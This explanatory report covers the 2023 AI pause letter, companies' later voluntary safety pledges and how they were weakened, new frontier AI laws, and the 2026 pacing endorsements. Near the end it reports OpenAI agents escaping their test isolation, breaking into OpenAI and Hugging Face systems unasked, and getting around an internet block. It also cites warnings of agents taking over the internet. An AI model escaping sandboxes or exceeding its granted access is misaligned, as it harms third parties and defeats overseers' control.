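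Musk's conduct is hard to reconcile with his signature. He had registered a company called X.AI in Nevada on 9 March, about two weeks before the letter's date. In April he talked on television about building a rival to ChatGPT, and in July he announced xAI. The pause he asked for would not have delayed his own company, because its model, Grok, was weaker than GPT-4, and it might have helped the company catch up. This doesn't prove bad faith, as he had been funding AI safety research since 2015, but it shows that a person could sign the letter, keep to its wording and still join the race that the signatories had condemned.

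Crediting the letter with a pause would require evidence that a laboratory postponed a planned training run because of the letter. The institute had every reason to publicise such a case and has not named one. A year after the letter was published, the institute's executive director wrote in *The Pause Letter* that the companies had not paused and had, if anything, sped up (Aguirre, 2024). One of Struckman and Kupiec's interviewees, Peter Reiner, a professor who works on the ethics of neuroscience, did think that companies had slowed down, but he admitted that it was impossible to know.

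### Why "more powerful than GPT-4" was hard to check

Even a willing laboratory would have had trouble proving that it was complying. Developers learn what a model can do by training and then testing it, whereas the signatories wanted them to stop before training. The institute therefore suggested using the total computation in a training run as a rough measure of a model's power and applying the pause above some threshold. But OpenAI had not disclosed how much computation it had used to train GPT-4, so its competitors could not know exactly where a limit based on GPT-4 would lie.

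Any such limit would also go out of date. Altman told the senators that a threshold based on computation was the easiest kind to set, but that it would have to change as developers found more efficient methods. If better methods halved the computation needed to match GPT-4, for example, a laboratory could use 60 per cent of what GPT-4 took and build a stronger model while staying well under the limit. Altman preferred thresholds based on what a model can do, such as help to create new biological agents. He thought these would be more accurate but harder to define.

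Outsiders could not easily tell whether a large training run was happening. Altman's denial in April that GPT-5 was in training conflicted with a February analysis by the bank Morgan Stanley, according to The Decoder (2023), and the public had only his word to settle the matter. He also said that OpenAI was "doing other things on top of GPT-4" that raised safety issues the letter left out. This criticism was fair, because a company can make an existing model more capable by training it further or connecting it to other software, without starting the kind of giant run the signatories had in mind.

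### The case against a pause

Some critics thought the institute was worried about the wrong dangers. The letter's first footnote cited *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a paper on the risks of large language models by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues. Within days, Bender, Gebru and their colleagues objected that the letter concentrated on hypothetical risks and neglected harm that companies were already doing, such as exploiting workers and concentrating power in a few hands. According to Columbia Journalism Review, others suspected industry leaders of exaggerating the danger to look both powerful and responsible. That suspicion fits this letter poorly, because the heads of the leading laboratories had refused to sign it.

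The institute replied that people could worry about present and future harms at once, and pointed to its support for the European Union's AI Act. Struckman and Kupiec's findings support this reply. A large majority of the signatories they reached did not foresee an apocalypse, and many worried about misinformation, lost jobs and the power of a few companies. But the critics were right that pausing work on the next model does nothing about models already on sale. Only the longer list of policies, such as liability and outside audits, would have helped with those.

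Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, had the opposite complaint. Thezvi's *On the FLI AI-Risk Open Letter* reports that he called the letter a step in the right direction but would not sign it because he thought a six-month pause was woefully insufficient. Altman, who did not want a pause, also asked what would happen after the six months, and whether everyone would then pause for another six. The Future of Life Institute replied that it had asked for *at least* six months. It conceded that the necessary reforms would take longer, but thought a pause would build the political will for them.

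It gave a different answer to people who feared that less careful developers or other countries would catch up during the pause. It said six months was too short for that. The pause therefore had to be long enough for fierce competitors to agree on safety protocols, but too short for anyone behind them to catch up. Extending it to finish the protocols would have weakened the argument that rivals didn't have enough time.

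The institute's better reply was its demand that all the key developers take part. It believed that the leading laboratories would like a pause but kept going because of competition, and that a joint public commitment would relieve the pressure on each of them. This works only if each company trusts the others to keep their word. Benjamin Kuipers, a computer scientist at the University of Michigan who signed the letter, thought a pause was unlikely partly because the companies lacked that trust.

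Other critics accepted that AI was dangerous but expected chips to keep improving and researchers to keep having ideas during a pause. When training resumed, developers could make a sudden jump in capability, and everyone else would have less time to get used to each new model.

The size of the jump depends on the length of the pause. Suppose the computation used in the largest training runs quadruples every year. After a six-month pause, developers could double the size of their next run at once, which would only take them to where they would have been without the pause. After three years, the increase would be 64-fold. The objection is therefore weak against a six-month pause and much stronger against the long halt that Yudkowsky wanted.

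One reply is to raise the limit gradually after a pause. The OpenAI statement that the institute quoted already included a similar idea, an agreement to limit how fast computation grows. But someone would have to enforce the limit just when developers had the most to gain from exceeding it.

### Effects on politics

The Future of Life Institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023) claimed that the institute's letter had "kicked off the global conversation about AI risk". It listed a stronger draft of the European AI Act, hearings in Congress, meetings at the White House and polls showing public concern. All of these came after the letter, but also after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022.

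The strongest evidence of the letter's influence comes from direct responses to it. According to the institute, UNESCO used the letter to urge member states to act faster on its principles for AI ethics. In April 2023, a dozen members of the European Parliament who were working on the AI Act replied with an open letter, sharing some of the concerns and calling for a world summit on AI. The Act was first proposed in 2021, so the institute could at most have influenced later drafts.

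The letter influenced discussion at a Senate hearing on 16 May but probably did not bring the hearing about. Senator Josh Hawley asked the witnesses whether they supported a six-month moratorium on any further AI development. Gary Marcus, a psychologist who had signed the letter, corrected him, saying it covered only systems beyond GPT-4. Marcus said he took the letter "spiritually, not literally", and would rather stop companies from deploying models to 100 million people without outside review. The exchange also prompted Altman to state OpenAI's training plans on the record. Fortune traced the hearing and a White House meeting earlier that month to worries about ChatGPT that had begun with teachers' alarm over cheating on homework.

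The polls are weaker evidence than the institute suggested. In early April the polling company YouGov found that about 69 per cent of American adults supported a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development. YouGov almost certainly asked because of the letter, but without an earlier poll on the same question, nobody can tell whether the letter changed people's minds or gave them a chance to express a view they already held.

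At the first AI Safety Summit, held at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, 28 countries signed a declaration on cooperation. The letter plausibly helped to make the subject respectable for heads of government, and the European parliamentarians' call for a summit is some evidence of that. But on 30 May the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Altman, Hassabis and Amodei all signed it, which they could do without changing anything about their work. The British government announced the summit in June, and a warning from the people building the technology probably influenced that decision more than the letter, which those people had declined to support.

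By September 2023, Marcus was complaining of plenty of talk and photo opportunities but no new laws. Companies had made safety promises to the White House in July, but they had not promised to stop training. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the four biggest laboratories endorsed a slower pace in September 2026, but it is hard to credit the letter with that three and a half years later.

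### From a pause to a prohibition

The institute's next major appeal, the Statement on Superintelligence, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence instead of relying on companies to volunteer. The institute defined superintelligence as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. The prohibition would last until most scientists agreed that developers could build it safely and keep it under control, and until the public clearly supported going ahead. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* covered the statement on 22 October 2025.

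The signatories again described what they had signed differently. One wrote in Asia Times that it was an unequivocal demand for a global ban, unlike the temporary pause of 2023. Russell insisted that it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a requirement for adequate safety measures (Hardin, 2026, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*). His reading fits the condition about safety, since requiring developers to prove a product is safe before making it is something like a licensing rule. It fits the other condition less well, because the public could refuse a system that scientists considered safe.

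Bengio, Russell and Wozniak signed both appeals. For the later one, the institute also recruited the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, the conservative broadcasters Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck, Prince Harry and Meghan, evangelical leaders, and Mike Mullen, a retired admiral who had been the top American military officer. By 2026 the institute had counted 134,015 signatures, more than four times as many as the pause letter received.

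The institute published a poll of Americans alongside the Statement. 64 per cent thought that nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agreed it was safe and controllable, and 5 per cent supported the status quo of unregulated development. Tegmark cited the second figure to claim that 95 per cent of Americans "don't want a race to superintelligence". That goes too far, because a person can want some regulation and still want their country to develop superintelligence first. The 64 per cent majority is the better measure of support for the Statement.

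A prohibition would bind companies that ignored the 2023 letter if governments enacted and enforced it. But the signatories did not say which governments should act, or who would decide that scientists agreed and the public had consented. Their threshold, superintelligence, is also even harder to identify than "more powerful than GPT-4". In 2023 people could test a finished model against GPT-4, but a regulator enforcing this prohibition would have to recognise superintelligence before anyone had built it.

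## Did companies keep the safety promises they made after 2023?

AI companies kept many of the promises they could meet by running tests and publishing reports. By mid-2026, however, the leading developers had weakened or dropped their promises to stop if a model became too dangerous. All of these public promises were voluntary and carried no legal penalty of their own. Unlike most signatories of the 2023 pause letter, the companies trained frontier models themselves, so their promises could have directly restrained frontier development.

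### Two promises from 2018

OpenAI made the most far-reaching of these promises in its 2018 charter, five years before governments began asking for any. It promised to stop competing with and start helping any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building artificial general intelligence (AGI) before OpenAI did. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the project would succeed within two years. The charter defined AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. OpenAI made the promise because it worried that the last stage of building AGI would become a race with no time for safety.

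OpenAI kept the right to judge whether a rival shared its values and how close that rival was. It has not announced that any rival qualifies. The obvious candidate is Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021 with safety as its stated purpose. The two companies compete for the same customers.

In *Our principles*, published in April, Altman (2026) restated OpenAI's principles but left out the promise to step aside for a rival. Euronews (2026) took this to mean that OpenAI would no longer do so. That may be premature, because the charter containing the promise was still on the company's website in June. Altman also expected periods when OpenAI would have to work with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further, but OpenAI could do that and still compete with its rivals. He promised to be open about when, how and why OpenAI's principles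 change, yet he did not mention the omitted promise.

In 2018 thousands of Google employees objected to Project Maven, a contract to help the American military analyse drone footage. Google responded that June by publishing AI principles that listed applications it would not pursue, including weapons and other technologies "whose principal purpose or implementation is to cause or directly facilitate injury".

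Google lost business because of this promise. It let the Maven contract lapse, and in October 2018 it withdrew from the bidding for a Pentagon cloud-computing contract worth up to $10 billion. Google said that it could not be sure the work would fit its principles and that it lacked some of the necessary government certifications. Even allowing for the missing certifications, Google probably gave up work it would otherwise have pursued, which few signatories of AI principles can claim.

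### What companies promised governments

In July 2023 the White House announced commitments from seven companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more joined in September, and Apple followed in July 2024. They promised to do eight things:

- have people inside and outside the company attack their models to find dangerous behaviour (red-teaming);
- share information about risks with one another and with governments;
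- protect unreleased model weights from theft;
- reward outsiders who report flaws;
- help people recognise AI-generated sound and images;
- report publicly on what their models can and cannot safely do;
- do research on risks to society;
- apply AI to problems such as climate change and cancer.

None of the eight promises required a company to hold back a model. The July wording also covered only models more powerful than any then on the market, so a company some way behind the leaders could have released new models that the promises didn't cover. The September wording fixed this by comparing each new model with the company's own best.

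At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies made more demanding commitments. Each promised to publish the thresholds at which it would consider a severe risk intolerable, and "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not keep the risks below them. The companies chose their own thresholds. The signatories included Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, xAI, France's Mistral and China's Zhipu, now called Z.ai.

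The companies were to explain the details of their safety promises in frontier safety policies, written statements of which dangerous capabilities a company tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Anthropic had published the first in September 2023. By early 2026, 11 other companies had adopted something similar, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation.

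### From a test result to a safeguard

Anthropic (2023) modelled its "AI Safety Levels" loosely on the biosafety levels that laboratories use for dangerous organisms. As in the biologists' containment scheme of 1975, each higher level required stricter precautions. Anthropic placed its existing models at level 2. It reserved level 3, or ASL-3, for models that would substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, or that showed early signs of being able to act and copy themselves without human help.

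Under the policy, for example, Anthropic tested whether a model could significantly help someone with basic technical training, such as a science degree, make and use a biological weapon. If it could, the policy required security good enough that criminals and other non-state attackers were unlikely to steal the model's weights, and controls on the finished product to stop users from getting dangerous help. Anthropic committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if it could not put these protections in place in time.

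In May 2025 Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4 and could not rule out that the model had crossed the threshold, so it switched on the ASL-3 protections as a precaution. These included classifiers, separate models that check users' questions and Claude's answers and block dangerous material. Anthropic (2026) credits the policy with pushing the company to build them. Anthropic has an interest in saying so, but the account is plausible, since the policy gave staff a deadline and a definite thing to build. Because the protections were ready and their cost was reasonable, the episode did not show whether Anthropic would have paused otherwise.

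Anthropic also loosened its policy shortly before the ASL-3 safeguards fell due. In 2023 it had promised to define the next level, ASL-4, before training any model that needed ASL-3. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), it dropped that promise in March 2025 because dangerous capabilities do not arrive in distinct levels. On 14 May 2025 it narrowed the ASL-3 security standard to exclude sophisticated insiders. Anthropic argued that misuse was more likely to come from many users getting round the controls than from one employee stealing the model's weights. That may be right, but a company that can redefine a safeguard in the month it falls due is under much less pressure than the original wording suggested.

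Smaller lapses became public because Anthropic reported them. In October 2024 it disclosed that it had finished one round of tests three days late and had left some basic techniques out of others (Anthropic, 2026). In response, it extended the interval between rounds from three months to six, saying this would avoid rushed work.

### Scoring the promises

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, turned the eight White House commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions. They looked for public evidence, up to the end of 2024, that each of the 16 companies had done what it promised. Two researchers separately scored every company on every question and agreed on about three-quarters of the 480 scores. The whole team discussed the rest.

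The average score was 53 per cent. OpenAI scored highest, with 25 of 30 points, and Apple scored lowest, with four. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69 per cent, and the eight that joined in September 2023 averaged 45 per cent.

The companies scored lowest on showing that they protected their model weights, averaging 17 per cent. (Wang and colleagues also give 22.9 per cent in one place, but eleven companies scored zero and none scored above 66.7, so the average cannot exceed 20.8.) Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government. All 16 companies reported what their models could do, but any company would do that to sell its models.

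These scores measure disclosure more than conduct. Companies had promised public reports under only one of the eight headings, so some may have scored zero for work they did but did not disclose, and there are good reasons not to disclose security work. Other scores are too generous. Companies averaged 92 per cent on marking AI-generated sound and images, partly because those that made no such models got the points automatically. The scores also cannot show whether a company changed its behaviour after signing, because Wang and colleagues had no earlier scores for comparison. They recommended that companies report what they had done about a promise six months after making it.

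The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers fewer companies but draws on later evidence, and it includes developers that made no promises to the White House. Seven outside experts graded nine developers on 37 indicators, using public material up to 3 June 2026 and a survey that five of the companies completed. They graded the quality of each company's safety practices, whether or not it had promised them. One of the six areas was existential safety, meaning preparation for AI that could threaten human survival.

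| Company | White House promises with public evidence, end of 2024 | Overall grade, July 2026 | Existential safety, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 80% | C+ | D+ |
| OpenAI | 83% | C | D+ |
| Google | 77% | C | D |
| Meta | 67% | D+ | F |
| Z.ai | Did not sign | D- | F |
| Alibaba | Did not sign | D- | F |
| xAI | Did not sign | F | F |
| DeepSeek | Did not sign | F | F |
| Mistral | Did not sign | F | F |

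The institute has long campaigned for stronger action on AI, and several of the graders share its concerns, as Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) pointed out. Mistral objected that the Index penalises open-weight developers, whose customers add their own safety controls. The letter grades therefore depend heavily on what the graders think a company ought to do.

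Two of the findings are easier to check against what companies had promised. Z.ai had still not published a safety framework two years after signing the Seoul commitments under its former name, Zhipu. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if their models approached a danger threshold. The graders called this a "moving goalpost" and thought it had undermined safety policies across the industry.

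Neither exercise covered models that a company finished and then held back, but testimony in a lawsuit provides some evidence. Zico Kolter chairs the safety committee of OpenAI's controlling non-profit, which can halt a release. Not For Private Gain's *Sept 2026 update* (2026) quotes his testimony in the trial between Elon Musk and Sam Altman that "there were two times where we sort of formally requested a delay of models". The group, which campaigns to keep OpenAI under non-profit control, calls this limited evidence that the oversight works, but it is still better evidence of restraint than a high score for publishing documents.

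In November 2026 OpenAI began letting four outside organisations, including the evaluators METR and Apollo Research, assess its safeguards from inside the company, according to its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Wang and colleagues had only what companies chose to publish. Assessors on site can also compare a promise with what staff do, though OpenAI can end the arrangement.

### Google and OpenAI change their terms

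On 4 February 2025, Google removed its list of forbidden AI applications, which had included weapons. It promised instead to use human oversight and respect "widely accepted principles of international law and human rights". Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and James Manyika, a Google senior vice-president, justified the change by saying that countries were competing for leadership in AI and that democracies should lead. They did not argue that the old list had been wrong about the harm weapons do. Human Rights Watch said the decision showed why voluntary principles cannot replace binding law.

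Google's promise lasted more than six years, far longer than most in this field. The company dropped it after deciding that refusing military work would help adversaries. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta also reversed earlier bans on military uses between 2024 and 2026, although Anthropic kept limits on domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons.

OpenAI changed its frontier safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, in April 2025. Under the first version, from December 2023, the company would release a model only if it rated the risk as medium or lower after adding safeguards. Under the new version, OpenAI "may adjust" its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system "without comparable safeguards".

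OpenAI reasoned that such a release would raise the danger to everyone, so its own safeguards would prevent less harm. It would adjust them only if it first confirmed that the danger had really changed, announced the adjustment publicly, checked that the change did not meaningfully add to the overall risk, and remained more protective than the other developer.

Those conditions narrow the exception, but OpenAI decides whether it has met them. Steven Adler, who used to work on safety at the company, noticed that it had also cut back a promise to test fine-tuned versions of its models and had left this off its list of changes. The larger problem is that when several companies adopt the same exception, one competitor's careless release could free them all from their stricter rules, even if each would have preferred that everyone keep them.

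### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic's change in February 2026 drew the most criticism, because the company had emphasized its promise more than any other. *Responsible Capability Scaling*, its reply to the British government, described the commitment to pause as perhaps the most notable part of the policy. The May 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* still called the policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy" dangerous models without adequate safeguards. In version 3.0, the company sets out the measures it thinks the whole industry needs, but says "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

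Anthropic gradually widened the exceptions to its safety rules. In 2023 it decided not to count other companies' models when judging how much danger its own would add, because counting them could start a "race to the bottom". It allowed itself to loosen the rules only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. From October 2024 it could loosen them if a competitor was about to cross one of the thresholds without equivalent safeguards and this posed a serious risk to the world. Since 2026 it has been able to loosen them without a competitor acting first.

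Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations, both involving AI that could replace or greatly speed up the work of top research teams. The first is when Anthropic has such a model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. The second is when every competitor with such a model has strong protections and Anthropic's are weaker. Neither promise covers a close race against a careless rival, when the temptation to cut corners is greatest. A delay in the first situation would end as soon as Anthropic believed it had lost its lead.

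Anthropic gave several reasons. The danger depends on what all developers do, and if careful ones stop, careless ones determine how fast the technology advances. Its thresholds had also proved hard to apply. Claude passed most of the quick tests on biological weapons, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high. Laboratory studies took so long that stronger models were available before the studies finished. Some of the protections Anthropic had expected to need were beyond what a single company could provide. RAND, a research institute, had judged that security against the most capable states was "currently not possible". Anthropic had also hoped that governments would act as the dangers became clearer, but in its view they mostly had not.

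Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite of Anthropic's policy, argued in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company had always reserved the right to revise its commitments if other developers did not match them. He conceded that readers could easily have thought Anthropic was binding itself irrevocably. Karnofsky is right about the October 2024 version, but the emergency exception in the 2023 version was much narrower, and anyone who relied on that text had reason to expect a firmer commitment.

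Many people relied on Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, quotes Oliver Habryka, who runs the discussion site LessWrong, as saying that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. In 2023 Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger scolded a critic for doubting that the conditions for a pause were clear. Habryka thought the old policy was unworkable and that Anthropic was right to abandon it, but he wanted the company held to account for having made the promise. Thezvi agreed that it was more honest to drop the commitment openly than to break it quietly later, and concluded that the experiment in voluntary self-governance was over.

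Williams and Freund were hostile to the change at first but came to favour it mildly. They had doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and they thought that keeping the promise on paper would have tempted the company to understate the danger of its models. In place of the promise, Anthropic now publishes a list of safety goals and, every three to six months, a report on the risks of its models, including some that only its own staff use. Williams and Freund valued this but noted that Anthropic still largely evaluates itself. They also argued that if, as Anthropic says, only collective action can solve the problem, the company should be pushing harder for regulation.

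Some of the predicted damage has not occurred. Anthropic kept its existing ASL-3 protections, and in April it clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it saw fit. That month it also withheld Claude Mythos Preview from the general public because of the model's skill at finding software flaws. The rewritten policy had just dropped its references to cyber operations, so one of the company's most visible acts of restraint that year concerned a danger its main safety policy no longer covered. Anthropic was evidently willing to hold a model back without a written promise. But outsiders cannot predict when it will do so again, and rivals deciding whether to hold back their own models cannot count on it.

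### What became law

Frontier safety policies are the best evidence that self-governance can provide a basis for law. California, New York and the European Union now require large developers to have them. Williams and Freund describe the companies' policies as a foundation for these rules, and CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus on regulating frontier AI by requiring developers to write, publish and implement safety frameworks.

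California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act apply in full to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ calculations and have annual revenue above $500 million. The European Union's AI Act sets binding duties for the most capable models, and its code of practice describes one way to meet them. Signing the code is voluntary, and Meta refused, but companies that don't sign must show the European Commission that they comply by some other means.

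| What companies had promised | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York, as amended) | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety policy | Required | Required | Full version goes to the regulator, a summary to the public where needed |
| Follow it | Required | Required | Required of signatories |
| Let outsiders test models | Must disclose whether they did | Must disclose whether they did | Generally required for the riskiest models |
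| Share information on dangers | Report serious incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | Report them within 72 hours | Report them within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Hold back a model that is too risky | No general duty | No general duty | Signatories may go ahead only if they judge the risk acceptable |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | Under the AI Act, 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
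| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | Duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026 |

In all three places, a company that drops or ignores its safety policy now faces legal risk, which it did not in 2023. But the two American states mostly made compulsory what the leading companies were already doing, and left out the promise that would have restricted them most. The RAISE Act that New York's legislators passed in June 2025 would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $30 million. The final version has no such ban and caps fines at $3 million. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a stricter bill in 2024, after OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, and signed SB 53 a year later. The companies' existing practices may have shown legislators what was feasible, but may also have made it easier for them to require nothing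 more.

NIH wrote the safety rules it attached to its grants in 1976, whereas California's SB 53 enforces a policy that the company writes. A developer can weaken its policy as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days, so the law would not have stopped Anthropic from dropping its promise to pause. In any case, Anthropic keeps a separate document, its Frontier Compliance Framework, to meet its legal duties. European signatories also decide for themselves what level of risk is acceptable, but a regulator can question their decision.

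The penalties also differ widely. A company with annual revenue of $10 billion could be fined up to $300 million in Europe, but at most $1 million for a single violation in California. A fine that small is unlikely to decide whether a frontier laboratory releases a model. The California law's other provisions, such as protection for employees who report dangers and a ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk, may matter more.

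### Proposals in Congress

No federal law requires frontier safety policies. The proposal with the longest record in Congress is the FRONTIER Act, which Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in the House of Representatives on 23 July 2026. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists its referral to the committees on energy and commerce and on science. As introduced, the bill would require large developers to undergo independent audits and publish transparency reports, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*.

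The bill grew out of a longer draft, the Great American AI Act. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* found that the draft defined a critical safety incident more broadly than the state laws by not requiring actual harm, but more narrowly by leaving out cases where a model deceives its developer to escape monitoring.

Trahan has since revised the FRONTIER Act, and two rival proposals have appeared. The newsletter Transformer compared all three in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws, and none had become law as of 4 December 2026.

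If the government could block dangerous models, the restraint would be binding, and the government would make a decision that the companies promised at Seoul to make themselves. However, Trahan's revised bill contains no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model, which is close to the licensing that OpenAI advocated in 2023.

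The SAFE AI Act is still a discussion draft, with one Republican backer. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable when their models harm third parties through unintended actions. It would also allow the government to require limits on how fast capabilities grow, which goes further than anything in the companies' safety policies. Most of its measures would take effect 18 months after Congress passed it.

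## Did the slowdown that AI companies endorsed in 2026 bind them?

The slowdown that AI companies endorsed in 2026 did not bind them, because nobody outside a company could make it slow down or keep it from speeding up again. The heads of the leading laboratories called for pacing, which means deliberately slowing the improvement of frontier models without stopping work. OpenAI then halted its most advanced training for less than two weeks in September, and Anthropic put off its next large training run from November to January at the earliest. Each company chose its own delay, set the condition for ending it and kept the right to judge whether it had met that condition.

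### From June to September

In June 2026 Anthropic said that it would expect to slow down if other developers verifiably did so too. This was a partial return to the idea of pausing, since four months earlier the company had dropped its promise to pause alone. But a conditional promise like this doesn't require a company to do anything until its rivals slow down and someone can verify that they have.

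In July, employees of the laboratories took up the problem of verification. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement with 1,171 signatories, warned that companies were close to automating AI research and that capabilities might then advance faster than anyone could understand or control them. The signatories included Dario Amodei of Anthropic, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer, and Jack Clark, who had defended OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-2 in 2019.

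The signatories, many of whom worked on training frontier models, asked the American government to support international work on the technology and oversight needed for a deliberate slowdown. They did not ask any company to slow down. They wanted society to have the option later, and said that intense competition discouraged individual companies and countries from slowing down first. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, added that he would like laboratories to start designing the mechanisms for a slowdown voluntarily, before the government got involved.

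That summer OpenAI lost control of some of its agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, the company was testing how well its models could hack and had reduced some safeguards for the test. The models got past the controls meant to isolate them and broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Nobody had told them to target Hugging Face. Not For Private Gain, a campaign group, counts more than 17,000 actions in one weekend.

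In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, dated 12 September, Amodei (2026) gave the incident as one of two reasons for slowing down. Nobody was hurt and the damage was small, but he thought a more capable group of agents with the same faults could cause a catastrophe, and that within 6 to 12 months such a group might be able to take over the entire internet. His other reason was recursive self-improvement. He wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its next generation.

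Amodei also explained why he had thought a pause made little sense in 2023. Models then could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone very well, so developers would have learned little about those dangers by studying the models for longer. Current models misbehave in ways that researchers can examine. He believed that an extra year or two before models reached critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk if developers used the time well.

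He proposed three steps, which need not happen in order:

- each frontier company gives outside evaluators lasting, employee-like access, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents;
- companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress;
- democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

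Anthropic committed only to giving access to the evaluators, whom Amodei compared to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. This access would let outsiders confirm a slowdown but did not require one.

Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis agreed with the call for a slower pace the same day, but each could still act differently. Kanchwala reports in *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'* that Altman backed safety evaluations, independent auditors and shared standards, and said that pacing did not mean stopping innovation. Altman also warned against concentrating control of AI in a few hands.

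Hassabis had already proposed a standards body that would test frontier models across the industry. In August, Siegler (2026) noted in *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* that other AI leaders had endorsed the plan but that there was no formal agreement to slow down. A testing body would affect the pace of development only if it could hold back a model that failed. Musk's agreement bound him no more than his signature on the 2023 letter had, and he launched a competing AI company after signing that letter.

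### OpenAI's halts

OpenAI first halted development in July, before the September endorsements, after the attack on Hugging Face became public. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that by 18 August the company had paused frontier training efforts and moved resources to safety. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published the same day, attributes the pause partly to early evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in the company's frontier safety policy.

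A model at that level can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* that Astra was its first model to reach that level and would need stronger safeguards.

The September halt followed another escape. On 20 September, an agent in training got around a block on internet access and reached an outside service, according to *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), a report in the Beijing newspaper 北京商报. OpenAI's monitoring caught it quickly, and the company considered it less serious than the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI announced the halt on 25 September. Condon (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that the announcement came hours after the company disclosed that its agents had also behaved unexpectedly on federal websites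 over the summer.

OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most advanced models, and stopped using them internally with tools. ChatGPT and the interface it sells to other companies stayed available. *OpenAI suspend l'entraînement de ses modèles, puis en sort un nouveau* (2026), from the French site Le Recul, reports that OpenAI released a new model with a critical cybersecurity rating four days after announcing the halt. If the report is right, the release was consistent with the announcement, which concerned models still in development, but customers could get a more capable model in the same week that OpenAI stopped training others for safety reasons.

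OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, only six days after the public announcement. Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026) puts the suspension at 11 days, counting from the escape on 20 September. OpenAI had promised to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", and it did tighten security and bar frontier models from the internet during training, according to KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access*.

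OpenAI gave up work it was already doing. According to 北京商报, it also decided not to restart the training run in which the agent had escaped. But the company stopped to repair a fault in its own systems, as it had in July, and would have had good reason to do so regardless of what its rivals agreed on 12 September. It expects to "hit pause" again when other problems appear.

### Anthropic's six weeks and 14 days

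Anthropic's delay is better evidence that the idea of pacing changed what a company did, because no accident prompted it. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November, announced that the company had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Anthropic wanted the time to improve the model's alignment and the security protecting its weights.

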